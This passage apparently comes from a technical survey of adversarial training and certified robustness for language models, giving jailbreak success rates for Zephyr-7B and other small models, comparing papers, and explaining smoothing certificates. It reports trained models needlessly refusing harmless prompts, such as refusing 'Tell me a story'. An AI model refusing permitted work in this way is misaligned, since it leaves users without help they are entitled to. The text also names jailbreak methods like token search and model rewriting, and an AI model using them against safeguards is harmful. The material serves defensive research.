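Both attacks succeeded less often on every model, but all six models also became less helpful, and Mistral's helpfulness fell sharply. As a remedy, Fu and Wang propose making the embedding matrix stretch different directions more evenly. This raised Vicuna's helpfulness to 65.1%, though attacks on it succeeded slightly more often, but lowered Llama 3.1's helpfulness to 29.7%. They also cut the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could itself explain gains in helpfulness.

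Like AutoAttack for images, *MixAT* counts a request as broken if at least one attack in its set succeeds. Its training method perturbs the embeddings of both the original requests and their paraphrases. The table gives its results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests, in percent. "Harmless answered" is the percentage of prompts answered in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

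| Training | Harmless answered | Token search | Rewriting by another model | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Token search (R2D2) | 33.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 50.0 | 12.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 |
| Perturbed activations | 93.2 | 45.0 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| Perturbed paraphrases | 74.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Perturbed paraphrases and token search | 56.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

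R2D2 completely blocked the kind of attack used in its training, but for more than three quarters of the requests, at least one attack succeeded. Testing against a single attack can therefore be very misleading. Combining paraphrases with embedding perturbations worked much better, but its 15% attack success rate comes from 6 requests out of 40, so the true rate for similar requests could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%.

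How often the training causes needless refusals depends on the model and the prompts. Zephyr trained on perturbed paraphrases still answered 97.5% of a set of plainly harmless requests, but Llama 3 8B with the same training answered only 40% of the XSTest prompts, down from 98%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and harmful requests showed the same difference. Multiple-choice benchmarks can fail to reveal needless refusals because testers often run them without the formatting that marks a chat. Direct counts of refusals are also rough, since *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, detects refusals by keywords.

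Attack scores from different papers can also disagree. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that an attack in which another model rewrites the requests succeeded on 40% of them against R2D2 and 10% against their own Zephyr model. *MixAT* reported the reverse ranking for the same attack, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the released version of that Zephyr model. Both tests used 40 requests, so differences in how the attack was run probably explain more of the disagreement than chance does.

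#### Covering more ways to ask

Hu and colleagues argue that most adversarial training focuses on finding the worst change to each training prompt and neglects the variety of prompts. For each of about 100 harmful answers, they use a text generator to produce 1,000 differently worded prompts, keep the 16 most effective, and then perturb the embeddings as before. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

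They also prove that the average worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from that on real ones by at most 2Mη, where M is the largest possible loss and η measures how far the generator's prompts are from the real distribution. The bound is useful only if η is small, which is hard to check for natural language. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the prompts used in training.

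All these experiments used small open models from 2023 and 2024. The results show which training methods help such models, but attack success rates may be very different for the leading models of late 2026.

### Certificates for a limited number of edits

When the set of permitted edits is small enough, one can test every variant of a text. If each word of a 20-word question has 8 permitted synonyms, there are 160 ways to replace one word and 12,160 ways to replace two. Running a classifier on all of these variants establishes whether any of them changes its prediction, whatever the size of the network. Replacing five words gives about 508 million variants, too many to test in practice with a large model.

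Interval bounds can cover all 10¹⁹ or so versions of the 20-word question in one calculation. For each word, the program starts from a box around the embeddings of the permitted synonyms. The bounds are loose, however, which limits the size of the network. According to the survey by Casadio and colleagues, this method had scaled to networks with about 100,000 parameters, and a tighter kind of bound had scaled to transformers with about a million.

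Randomised smoothing scales further because it only counts predictions. For text, the noise can consist of deleting words at random, as in *AdaptDel* (2025). Suppose each word disappears with probability q and class A wins a share p_A of the votes. If an attacker replaces r words, all of them disappear with probability qʳ, and the remaining text is then exactly what the original would have left. Class A therefore keeps at least

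p_A − (1 − qʳ)

of the votes. With q = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95, its share after five replacements is at least 0.54, so the prediction is safe. After six, the limit drops to 0.48 and there is no guarantee. Deleting 90% of the words leaves only about two from a 20-word question, so such strong noise suits long documents better than short questions.

*AdaptDel* certifies robustness to insertions, deletions and replacements with high probability. *CluCERT* (2025) instead replaces random words with similar ones and applies the vote to language models used as classifiers. By the time of the survey by Casadio and colleagues, smoothing had been applied to models with roughly a billion parameters. The standard method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) runs the model about 2,000 times per input.

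These certificates guarantee that a class label will stay the same under a limited number of edits. Five edits may be enough to reverse a sentence's meaning, and a certificate that covers them then guarantees a wrong answer. An ordinary paraphrase may need fifteen edits and fall outside the limit. Wrapping a harmful request in a paragraph of other text far exceeds the limit, so the only evidence that a chat model will refuse such requests comes from testing it with attacks.
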